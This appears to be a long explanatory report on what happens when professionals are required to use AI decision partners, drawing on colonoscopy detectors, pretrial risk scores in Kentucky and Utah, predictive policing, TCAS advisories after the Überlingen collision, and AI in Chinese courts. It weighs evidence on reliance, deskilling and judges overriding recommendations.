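# Mandated AI Decision Partners and Professional Judgment

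## Background: four professions and how their judgment is measured

An AI decision partner is a system that gives a professional a prediction, recommendation or warning about a case the professional must decide. Doctors, judges, police officers and pilots all work with such systems, and their employers, regulators and legislatures increasingly require them to. When use is required, the professional may not decide without the system's output, even if the final decision is theirs. This requirement may change how closely professionals attend to a case, how readily they disagree with the system, how well they work without it, and who is held responsible for the result. Most experiments address these questions only indirectly, because they compare work with a system to work without one and don't test the effect of making its use mandatory.

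### Four decisions

An endoscopist performing a colonoscopy passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for polyps, growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A detection system analyzes the video in real time and draws a frame on the monitor around anything that resembles a polyp. One such system, EndoMind, marks the spot with a blue square. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it in five German outpatient practices. The endoscopist decides immediately whether to look closer, remove the tissue or move on. If she removes it, a pathologist examines it and she learns what it was. If she misses an adenoma, nothing alerts her at the time. The error may surface much later as an interval cancer, one that appears between two scheduled examinations,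 or never. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice.

A judge deciding on bail has to predict what an arrested person will do if released. Dozens of American jurisdictions give the judge a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It has two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for new criminal activity, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. The inputs are the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and a local formula converts the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied four Utah counties where the judge makes the first decision from an electronic file, without a hearing. The file holds the charges, a paragraph or two from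 the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge looks up and, in randomly assigned cases, the PSA report. The judge may depart from the recommendation, though a statute can require judges to consider a score, as Kentucky's bail law does.

Feedback to the judge is slow and one-sided. Imai and colleagues counted new arrests over two years. A released defendant who commits a crime in that time exposes a mistake, but a defendant in jail has no chance to show that jail was unnecessary. The decision therefore determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

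R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) divides predictions for police officers into person-based and place-based. Person-based tools estimate an individual's risk. Durham Constabulary in England used one called HART to inform decisions about police bail. Place-based tools mark locations on a map. In Philadelphia in 2015, a program called HunchLab marked the three 500-by-500-foot squares where it forecast the most crime in each police district during each shift. According to *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions register of program evaluations, the experiment varied what officers had to do with the squares. In some districts, officers heard about them at roll call and kept an eye on them when time allowed. In others, officers in a marked or unmarked car spent the whole shift on them.

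This is one of the few trials in which the degree of obligation differed, but its results are hard to interpret. Compared with control districts, those with dedicated marked cars had 46% fewer property crimes and 24% more violent crimes. Districts where officers had only heard about the squares had 56% more violent crimes. Each condition covered only five districts, and the outcome was crime, which depends on many things besides an officer's judgment.

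An officer patrolling a predicted square seldom learns whether the prediction was right. If no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong, or the patrol car may have deterred the offender. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) reports officers' views of the predictions, gathered during about 100 ride-along shifts in the same experiment. Two officers complained that roughly the same squares had come up "three nights in a row" without a violent crime, and that a recent homicide had happened a block outside one. Nobody checked their recollection against the maps. Another officer, who had worked in her district for years, liked the squares because they took her down streets she had never patrolled.

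Police data also reflect earlier police decisions. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chance of a crime coming to police attention varies with race, sex and age, so an arrest is a poor stand-in for an offense. Place-based tools can amplify the distortion, because patrols record more crime where they go and those records attract more patrols. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), 40 simulated officers in Baltimore began fairly evenly spread across neighborhoods and were noticeably more concentrated after 300 days. A department that checked its forecasts against its own arrest records could therefore find them accurate because the forecasts had influenced where officers patrolled and made arrests.

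A pilot monitoring an autopilot has a different task, because the autopilot acts without waiting for approval. It holds the altitude, heading or route that the crew selected, displays its current mode and disconnects with a warning under certain conditions. The pilot decides whether to leave it engaged or take over. Feedback can arrive within seconds, since a wrong altitude shows on the instruments, but it can also come late. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that an automatic controller may hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem has grown beyond control.

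### Four kinds of system

Most autopilots are rule-based automation. Engineers specified in advance what the system does in each condition, and a pilot can in principle learn those rules. The PSA is a statistical score, calculated with a fixed formula that researchers derived from past cases. A judge who receives the report can see all nine inputs and the events in the person's record that they are based on.

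A polyp detector is a learned classifier. Its developers give a neural network many colonoscopy images in which people have marked the polyps, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the marks. Nobody writes the rule the network applies or can read it from the trained network. Aviation regulators treat this as a break with earlier practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that traditional design assurance cannot establish the safety of such systems. An FAA (2024) briefing also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which can change during operation. The distinction also matters to users, because their experience of a system's mistakes is less useful if the system has since changed.

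Language models produce text, which often can't be checked against a single correct answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts the overseer of a risk score, who has one output to check, with the user of a language model, who must look for fabricated statements in fluent prose. Agents also take many intermediate actions by themselves, faster than a person can review them.

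A finding about one kind of system may not hold for another because the professional's chance of catching an error differs. A pilot can compare an autopilot's behavior with a known rule, and a judge can notice that a score leaves out a fact in the file, but an endoscopist shown a blue square can only look at the bowel again. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, urge similar caution about a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies of people working with AI. Most of those studies predate the strongest language models, and many used simple classifiers. Their results also varied widely, and 97.7% of that variation reflected differences between the studies rather than chance, so their average effect is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

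Judges in different places can respond to the same tool in opposite ways. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that when judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, disagreed with the PSA recommendation, the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. In Utah the judges were harsher. When they had the report, they set cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 46.1% of all cases. The scores work the same way in both places, but the local formula and the judges differ, so a study of "the effect of the PSA" in one county partly measures the effect of that county's formula and judges.

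### Hits, misses, false alarms and reliance

A professional or a system can correctly detect something that is there (a hit), fail to detect it (a miss), or detect something that is not there (a false alarm). In *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted as a human false alarm any object that an endoscopist first suspected but that turned out not to be a polyp. On images from 116 patients, the detector produced no more false alarms than experienced endoscopists.

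In ordinary practice nobody knows how many adenomas a bowel contains, so researchers cannot calculate the hit rate. They use the adenoma detection rate instead, the share of examinations in which the examiner finds at least one adenoma. Lux and colleagues measured 34.5% with EndoMind and 32.9% without it, among 914 patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 4.5 percentage points to a gain of 7.7. Lux and colleagues estimated that a conclusive test would need more than 6,000 patients per group. The rate also does not measure the number or size of the adenomas found. Examiners found almost the same number in both groups, 261 with the system and 264 without, but 73.9% of those in the system group were smaller than 6 millimeters, compared with 61.4% in the other group.

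For the judge, a false alarm is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released, and a miss is the release of someone who then offends. The selective labels problem makes the false alarms impossible to count. Ben-Michael and colleagues got round it by letting chance decide in which cases the judge saw the score. Call the share of arrestees who would behave well if released *y*. Some of them the judge releases, and those can be counted. The rest are the false alarms:

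false alarms = *y* − (share released who behaved well)

Nobody knows *y*, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the score, so it cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. Suppose that out of 100 arrestees, a judge without the score releases 55, and 47 behave well while 8 offend. With the score, the judge releases 60, and 50 behave well while 10 offend. The judge then makes three fewer false alarms and two more misses with the score, a net gain of one correct decision per 100 arrestees. In the actual Dane County data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and the analyst must choose how much weight to give each kind of mistake.

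Error counts do not show how a professional used the advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* against using agreement with the system as a substitute for measuring either. For example, two professionals might have the same 90% agreement rate with a system that is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One rejects exactly the ten wrong recommendations and gets all 100 cases right, while the other rejects ten right recommendations, accepts the ten wrong ones and gets 80 cases right.

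Agreement with the advice is also ambiguous because the professional might have reached the same decision alone. Experimenters often record a first judgment, then show the advice and record any change. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of step-by-step procedure. It helps separate influence from coincidence, but it also gives people an independent opinion to defend, which an endoscopist watching live video may not have formed. Twenty of the 22 also relied on novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced professionals.

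### Three readings of skill

Showing that a system has changed a professional's skill requires measuring their unaided performance before the system arrived, their aided performance with it, and their unaided performance afterwards. The invented figures below show how many adenomas two endoscopists find out of 100 present.

| | Unaided before | Aided | Unaided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist A | 70 | 82 | 62 |
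| Endoscopist B | 70 | 82 | 76 |

A trial that covers only the first two columns shows the same benefit for A and B, 12 more adenomas per 100. The last column shows that A has lost ability (deskilling) and B has gained it (sharpening). Someone who left out the first column and measured A only after the system arrived would see 82 with it and 62 without. They might credit the system with 20 extra adenomas, though A used to find 8 of those by herself.

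The readings must also be comparable. If the later patients have fewer adenomas, detection falls even when skill hasn't changed, and Margondai and colleagues note that critics raised an objection of this kind against the best-known colonoscopy study of deskilling. False alarms need counting as well, because an endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas but also raises fewer false alarms may simply have become more cautious about flagging them. A trainee who has worked with the system from the start has no first reading, so detecting a failure to learn requires a comparison with trainees who learned without the system.

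### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The worry about lost skill goes back to Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which dealt mainly with industrial process control and drew some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so the operator is out of practice when taking over requires more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

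Her argument depends on skills going unused, and how much that happens varies across the four professions. A pilot whose autopilot flies most of the route gets little manual practice. A judge with a risk score still reads the file and decides every case, so any loss of skill would have to come from thinking less about each one. Mitchell and colleagues extend her irony to AI agents, which take over much more of the work than a risk score does.

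Hospital managers now voice the same concern. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, answered with an example from surgery. He had once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology could handle many of those complications without open surgery. His example does not contradict Bainbridge's mechanism, since the younger surgeons may well have lacked the older skill, but patients needed that skill less often.

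## What it means to require an AI partner

A requirement to use an AI decision partner can come from a written rule or only from the way work is arranged. A written rule may be set by a statute, a regulator, a chief judge or an employer's manual, and it doesn't have to make anyone agree with the system. A judge who must look at a risk score but may then decide as she thinks best is required to use a system, and so is a pilot who must climb when a cockpit device signals a climb. These two requirements have little in common, so it matters whether people must follow the system's output or only look at it.

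### Six levels of obligation

Advice on request is the lowest level, and strictly speaking it is not required use. For example, Article 5 of *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a policy document from China's Supreme People's Court, gives all users, including judges, "rights to decide whether or not to use judicial AI assistance" and lets them stop using it.

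The next level is advice shown by default. Airliners carry TCAS, a rule-based collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponder signals. If another aircraft is on course to come too close, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" and marks that aircraft in amber. The crew cannot choose whether to receive this traffic advisory (TA), but they must not maneuver because of it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) quotes the FAA: "Do not deviate from an assigned clearance based only on TA information." The pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready. The Philadelphia officers who heard about predicted crime squares at roll call worked at roughly this level, as does a Utah judge who finds a risk report in the file.

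At the third level the professional must consult the system. In May 2024 China's Supreme People's Court published rules for a national database of model cases. The National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024) translates part of the rules. Under Article 19, courts hearing a case "shall search the case database" and decide with reference to similar cases in it. Under Article 21, judges may consider the reasoning in those cases but may not use it as the legal basis for the judgment.

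A stricter rule requires the professional to answer the advice with reasons. Article 21 also provides that if a prosecutor or a party relies on a case from the database, the court "shall respond in the reasoning of the judgment document." A party's argument triggers that duty, whereas under Kentucky's 2011 bail law the recommendation itself did. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a Kentucky judge could comply by saying a few words, such as "flight risk," over the phone. A written response that the losing side can attack on appeal is a much heavier burden than a brief spoken one, so rules at this level can differ a good deal in practice.

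Some professionals must follow the AI's advice unless a superior agrees otherwise. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes software in Chinese courts that raises an alert when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or internal guidelines. "Judges must justify deviations to court leadership before proceeding," Luo writes. This is his summary of his fieldwork and document analysis, not the text of a court rule. He does not say how often leadership refuses.

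The strictest requirement is that the professional must follow the advice. If the other aircraft keeps converging, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), a command such as "climb, climb." Since November 2003, the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, have required pilots to "respond immediately by following the RA as indicated." The only general exception is for a maneuver that would endanger the aircraft.

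Albright sorts decision systems differently, along a spectrum of four steps. The decision-maker gets no algorithmic information at the first step, predictions alone at the second, and both predictions and recommendations at the third. At the fourth, the rules have the algorithm dictate the outcome. Camner McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the first and last steps get most of the scrutiny, although the middle steps are common in lending, mental health care and the courts.

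Albright's middle steps differ in whether the system supplies a prediction or a recommendation. A prediction might be that a defendant is at moderate risk, while a recommendation might be to release him. Someone has to choose which action to recommend at each level of risk. The levels of obligation concern what the professional must do with the prediction or recommendation. The two scales overlap as follows.

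| Level of obligation | What the professional must do | What remains free | Place on Albright's spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | Nothing | Deciding without the system | No information, unless the professional asks |
| Shown by default | See or hear the output | Ignoring it | Prediction or recommendation |
| Must consult | Look it up and consider it | Departing without comment | Prediction or recommendation |
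| Must answer with reasons | Explain a departure | Departing on one's own authority | Recommendation |
| Must follow unless a superior agrees | Win approval for a departure | Proposing a departure | Recommendation |
| Must follow | Carry it out | Departing under a stated exception | Close to a binding rule |

The higher levels need a recommendation, because people cannot depart from a statement of risk unless an action is attached to it. Even the top level leaves more to the human than Albright's last step, a binding rule that leaves no human decision. The pilot still flies the maneuver himself and may refuse it if the aircraft would stall. Reformers often move along both scales at once, making a score compulsory and adding a recommendation in the same law. A before-and-after comparison then cannot show which change altered people's decisions.

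### Required humans and unwritten requirements

Rules can also require a human reviewer. The Supreme People's Court's opinion bars AI from replacing the judge "in any case," however far the technology advances, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Such rules stop an organization from letting the system decide without a person. A court can combine this duty with a rule that the person may not decide without the system, or impose only one of the two. People easily mistake the duty to have a human for a protection of that human's freedom, but a law that makes a judge sign every judgment does not ensure that she could have decided differently.

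Use can also be compulsory without a written rule, so the definition includes working arrangements. A practical test is whether the professional could decline to use the system on an ordinary day, still finish the work and face no adverse consequences. By this test, a doctor who uses a tool because it saves her time, and who could stop tomorrow, is not required to use it.

Workload can make it unrealistic to decline to use an AI system. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The city's intermediate court built a system based on language models in 2024, and it now covers 85 procedures, from filing to preparing documents. A judge who kept to the previous year's pace would have handled a third fewer cases than her colleagues. If court managers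 come to expect the higher figure, she has to use the system even if no rule requires it. The rise alone doesn't show that this has happened, or that the system caused all of the increase.

Staffing decisions can have the same effect. If a clinic buys a detection system and then dismisses the second doctor who used to check the images, the first doctor has nobody else to ask.

Fear of blame also puts pressure on professionals to follow recommendations. In Albright's model of bail decisions, a judge's reputation suffers if a released defendant offends. The damage is smaller if the judge followed a recommendation to release, and larger if the judge visibly ignored a harsher one. Albright illustrates this with a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail killed a person. Critics pointed out that the bail decision had not matched the risk assessment.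 She also quotes a school therapist on the difficulty of going against a score: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk." These anecdotes don't measure how many professionals yield to the pressure, but they do suggest that professionals are less free to reject advice once it is on record, even if it is formally optional.

The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Shanghai who saw the AI system's sentencing recommendation first found it very hard to depart from it, even if the facts might have justified a different sentence. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI also took 23% less time. An office that wants faster cases and more accepted recommendations therefore has reasons to expect its prosecutors to use the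 system. However, the figures compare cases with and without AI, so they do not measure the effect of requiring it, and the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

The alternative to using AI may also disappear, leaving a judge with every right to decline it but no other way to file a document. Chen, in *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, quotes the director of the Supreme People's Court's information center as saying that the smart court system "now connects to the desk of every working judge." It screens cases for references, recommends laws and drafts documents. In one court in Jiangsu province, judges told Luo that a drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice," with little room for their own views before a judgment became final. Lost skill would have the same effect, since someone who can no longer do the work unaided cannot decline help.

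### Überlingen and the case for binding advice

Collision-avoidance advisories test the definition where obligation is strongest. TCAS gives a recommendation about a situation the pilot must handle, and the pilot may not disregard that recommendation, so it meets the definition of required use. It is also the best-documented example of regulators deciding that professionals should give up their discretion.

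On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles near Überlingen, in southern Germany, at about 36,000 feet. The Zurich controller responsible for both planes was working two stations alone while his colleague rested, according to the German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

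Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS sounded a traffic advisory in both cockpits. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew began to do so. Seven seconds after that, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed within about two seconds. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the controller, who knew nothing of the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. He also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out twice that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the others did not act on this. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before impact, but the controller did not hear them. Both aircraft were descending when they collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

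BFU named the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as immediate causes. It also blamed the rules, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the operator's regulations also prohibited maneuvers opposite to an advisory. The Boeing crew's manuals told them to follow advisories but did not strictly require it. According to FlightGlobal, both crews had followed their own countries' standard procedures without departing from ICAO's standards. Officials later disagreed about what the rule had been. DW reported that European officials considered pilots bound to follow the onboard system, whereas Russian officials expected them to weigh it against the controller's orders and decide for themselves. In this report's terms, the Boeing crew treated the advisory as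 something to follow, while the Tupolev crew treated it as something to consult.

That mismatch was especially dangerous because TCAS coordinates its advice between aircraft. The unit that detects the threat first transmits its intended direction to the other aircraft, whose unit selects the opposite one. "Descend" was good advice for the Boeing as long as the Tupolev climbed. Once the Tupolev's crew descended instead, the Boeing's crew increased the danger by following their own TCAS instruction.

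Japan had come close to a similar disaster 17 months earlier. On January 31, 2001, a controller near Yaizu confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend toward a DC-10. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain had already reduced power and feared that pulling up would stall the aircraft, so he continued down. The two aircraft, with 677 people on board, passed within about 135 meters of each other, and nine people on the 747 were seriously injured. Investigators estimated that the aircraft would have passed about 1,600 feet apart vertically if the captain had followed the advisory, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the inquiry. They also judged that he had some spare speed for a climb. His airline's manual allowed a pilot to disregard an advisory he considered unsafe, and he appears to have done so in good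 faith but to have misjudged the risk of a stall.

The Japanese investigators asked ICAO to state explicitly that pilots should always comply with the advisory. ICAO's November 2003 amendment gave the advisory precedence over a controller's instruction and prohibited maneuvers in the opposite direction. Pilots must comply even if they believe they can see the other aircraft and judge it harmless, because they may be looking at the wrong one. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground still take precedence. The crew must tell the controller about the deviation as soon as their workload permits and return to the original clearance when the conflict is over.

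Three features of this situation support a binding rule. First, the crew has very little time to act. At cruising altitude the command comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the designers allow the crew five of those seconds to respond. Second, the pilot has less information than the system. The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots, and BFU explains that at night a crew can hardly judge another aircraft's height or distance by eye until a few seconds before impact. It concludes that "the crew has no better basis for a decision" than the advisory. Third, each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does, so a pilot who exercises independent judgment takes away the protection of people in the other aircraft.

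Tested reliability should be a further condition, but there was less evidence on it. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, prepared its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) before the Überlingen accident. The bulletin described seven incidents. In five, an inadequate response to an advisory reduced safety, and in two, an accurate response greatly improved it. In one of the five, a controller's instruction was the opposite of the advisory, as also happened at Überlingen. These incidents are useful as examples of how things go wrong, but seven chosen cases are not a basis for estimating how often the system's commands are right.

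A professor made this objection in a letter to FlightGlobal. He argued that the TCAS algorithms fail in some conflicts among several aircraft, and that the controller's mistake about direction had led the Tupolev's crew to believe a third aircraft was involved. He also wrote that the technical conditions for TCAS to reverse its advice had not been met, though he found it hard to imagine a better occasion for a reversal. He concluded that it would be "inappropriate to force pilots to follow algorithms which are inadequately analysed." Later changes to TCAS partly address his objection. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the version involved at Yaizu could not reverse an advisory in such a situation, but version 7.1, now mandatory in Europe, can. ICAO tightened the rule before that improvement arrived. The stronger argument for doing so was that a common rule was urgently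 needed, and that two crews each relying on their own judgment had no way to coordinate in half a minute.

Most work with AI decision partners lacks these features. An endoscopist can stop and look at the bowel again, and her patient's safety does not depend on whether another endoscopist follows the same system's advice. A judge has a file with facts that a risk score omits. Courts do have an interest in treating like cases alike, which resembles coordination, but a departure in one courtroom does not make a sound ruling in another dangerous, and a higher court can later correct the departure. A case for binding advice in medicine or law would therefore have to rest mostly on the system's reliability, and the standard of proof should be higher than it was for TCAS.

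### What Chinese judges have to do

China's courts are a different kind of test for the definition, because the written rules differ from the reported practice. Press reports have said that Chinese judges must consult AI in every case and explain any departure from its advice. Those reports are hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion, which makes AI output a reference only, leaves the decision and the responsibility with the judge, and lets users decline the system altogether.

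The duties in those press reports resemble older rules about searching for similar cases. The Library of Congress' *China* (2020) summarizes July 2020 guidance that required such a search in certain situations, such as when the relevant legal principle was unclear or a court president ordered one. The judge in charge had to do the search and was responsible for the accuracy of the results. If a party cited one of the Supreme People's Court's own Guiding Cases, the court had to state in its judgment whether it had referred to that case and why. Other earlier cases did not bind the judge. The 2024 rules on the case database extended the duty to search to cases in general.

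None of these provisions, as translated or summarized, requires a judge to consult AI. A judge who searches a catalog is not working with an AI decision partner, and people select the cases in the 2024 database, generally no more than two for each legal issue. That changes if software chooses which cases count as similar or compares a draft with them. Luo reports that judges must search among cases selected by an algorithm, and that internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. When an algorithm selects the cases, the duty to search is in effect a duty to consult AI.

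The 2022 opinion contains both tendencies. Article 5 protects the individual user's choice, while Article 8 supports software that automatically supplies judges with similar cases, and Article 10 supports tools that warn of deviations from the usual standards of judgment. Article 10 deals with court management, so a judge's superiors may receive these warnings. A provincial high court told Luo that the change was a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person."

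As written, the rule requires judges to search for precedents, so the press version overstates the obligation by making it a duty to consult AI. In the courts Luo describes, the press version may understate the obligation, since explaining a departure to one's superiors before ruling demands more than explaining it in the judgment. Luo's short account does not establish how many courts work this way, but it does show that Article 5 cannot settle whether judges must use AI, because a working arrangement can remove a choice that the text grants. The article also has no specific statute behind it. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, so the opinion operates alongside general rules on procedure and data protection.

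Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, president of China's Supreme People's Court, repeated the official position to the national legislature in March 2026, saying that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. His statement confirms that a judge who faces deviation alerts may disagree with the software, but it also leaves her responsible for a ruling that she may have adopted because disagreeing was too burdensome.

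A right to disagree with an AI system does little to protect professionals if they can be penalized for using it. Article 5 protects a judge's choice to ignore the system, but not from a poor appraisal or a lost promotion for making that choice. Article 22 of the 2024 rules adds pressure to use the database, because it makes a court's use of it part of evaluating the quality of cases. To protect disagreement, a law or union contract would have to bar employers from holding good-faith departures from the system against professionals. It would also have to give them enough time to disagree, since a judge with 744 cases a year has little time to explain in writing why the software was wrong.

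## Following, overriding and ignoring required advice

A professional who has to use a system can follow its recommendation, override it by seeing it and deciding against it, or ignore it by never taking it in. Legislators who make a score compulsory want it to change decisions. The best evidence on whether it does comes from American courts, because some states introduced a score on a known date and recorded judges' decisions before and after.

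### Kentucky's compulsory risk score

Kentucky had some form of pretrial risk assessment from the 1970s, but judges used it inconsistently. A law that took effect in June 2011 required it in every bail decision. The tool at that time was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a prior misdemeanor conviction added two. The total, between 0 and 24, put the defendant at low, moderate or high risk. A pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking and reported the risk level but not the points. The judge then decided in a few minutes. The law also made release without payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason.

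In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson used data on more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the law. According to The Intercept (2020), release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among defendants at low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

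The share of defendants who left jail changed much less. Defendants can also get out by paying, so Stevenson and Doleac (2018) looked at release by any route among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The release rate rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the default, it would have risen by 37 points, to 100%, so the law achieved about a ninth of the possible increase. Many of the people whom judges newly released without payment would probably have paid to get out anyway. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

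Judges varied widely around these averages. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge released 37% of them this way, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time.

Judges who overrode the recommendation by setting money bail may sometimes have had good grounds, since Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends. However, other research on Kentucky, summarized in *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

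A simple before-and-after comparison has two weaknesses here. The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. If fewer minor cases reach a judge, the release rate can fall even though no judge has become stricter. Kentucky also replaced the checklist with the PSA in July 2013, in the middle of the period when the effect faded. Judges' old habits are therefore a plausible explanation for the fading, but not the only one.

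### The duty to look and the recommendation

The 2011 law required judges to hear the risk level and set out how they should respond to it. Albright separated these two changes, using about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period in which the scoring method stayed the same. She left out the offenses for which police were now supposed to issue citations.

Before the law, the pretrial officer could mention the risk level on the phone but did not have to. If most judges were already hearing it, the new duty to look at it could not explain much of the change. Nobody recorded what was said on each call, so Albright used bail decisions to infer whether judges had heard the risk level. A defendant with 5 points counted as low risk and one with 6 as moderate, although the two were nearly alike. A judge who heard these labels would treat the two differently, but otherwise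 would have little reason to. She measured how sharply the rate of lenient bail (release without payment) changed at each boundary between risk levels, before and after the law.

| Boundary | What differs between the two sides | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | The label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | The label, the share with prior felony convictions and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

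Neither the low-risk nor the moderate-risk group had a recommendation before the law, and both had the same one afterwards, so the gap at the boundary between them reflects the label alone. That gap was 7.9 points when hearing the label was optional and 9.9 when it was compulsory. Because the first figure is 80% of the second, Albright concludes that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases.

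At the boundary between moderate and high risk, the law gave only the moderate side a recommendation. The gap grew by 6.2 points. Part of that growth could come from the 20% of cases in which judges were hearing the label for the first time. If *R* is the effect of the recommendation and *L* the effect of the label at this boundary, then

6.2 = *R* + 0.2 × *L*

The label's effect was at most 8.1 points, because 80% of it cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. *R* is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, and the duty to look added at most 1.6 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the boundary received lenient bail, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases.

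The 80% estimate is rougher than it looks. The period before the law lasted less than three months, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points was not statistically significant. The calculation also assumes that judges consulted the label equally often at both boundaries, and that judges who had not been using it would respond as the others did. Albright therefore ran a second check on people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label gave no new information. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

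A recommendation may thus change a judge's decision even though requiring the judge to hear a score has little effect. This fits with Stevenson's finding that judges mostly overrode the default. Albright found that lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, across all low- and moderate-risk cases. More than half of these defendants still got money bail against the recommendation. The legislature had asked for a large change, recommending lenient bail in 90% of cases when judges had been granting it in 32%. A cut-off of about 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched existing practice. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so they do not show whether the recommendation still had this effect by 2016.

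### Better prediction or less blame

Albright tested two explanations for the recommendation's effect. It might improve a judge's prediction of what the defendant will do, or it might lower the personal cost of being wrong. In her model, a judge compares two expected costs:

cost of lenient bail = chance of misconduct × blame for that misconduct

cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing someone

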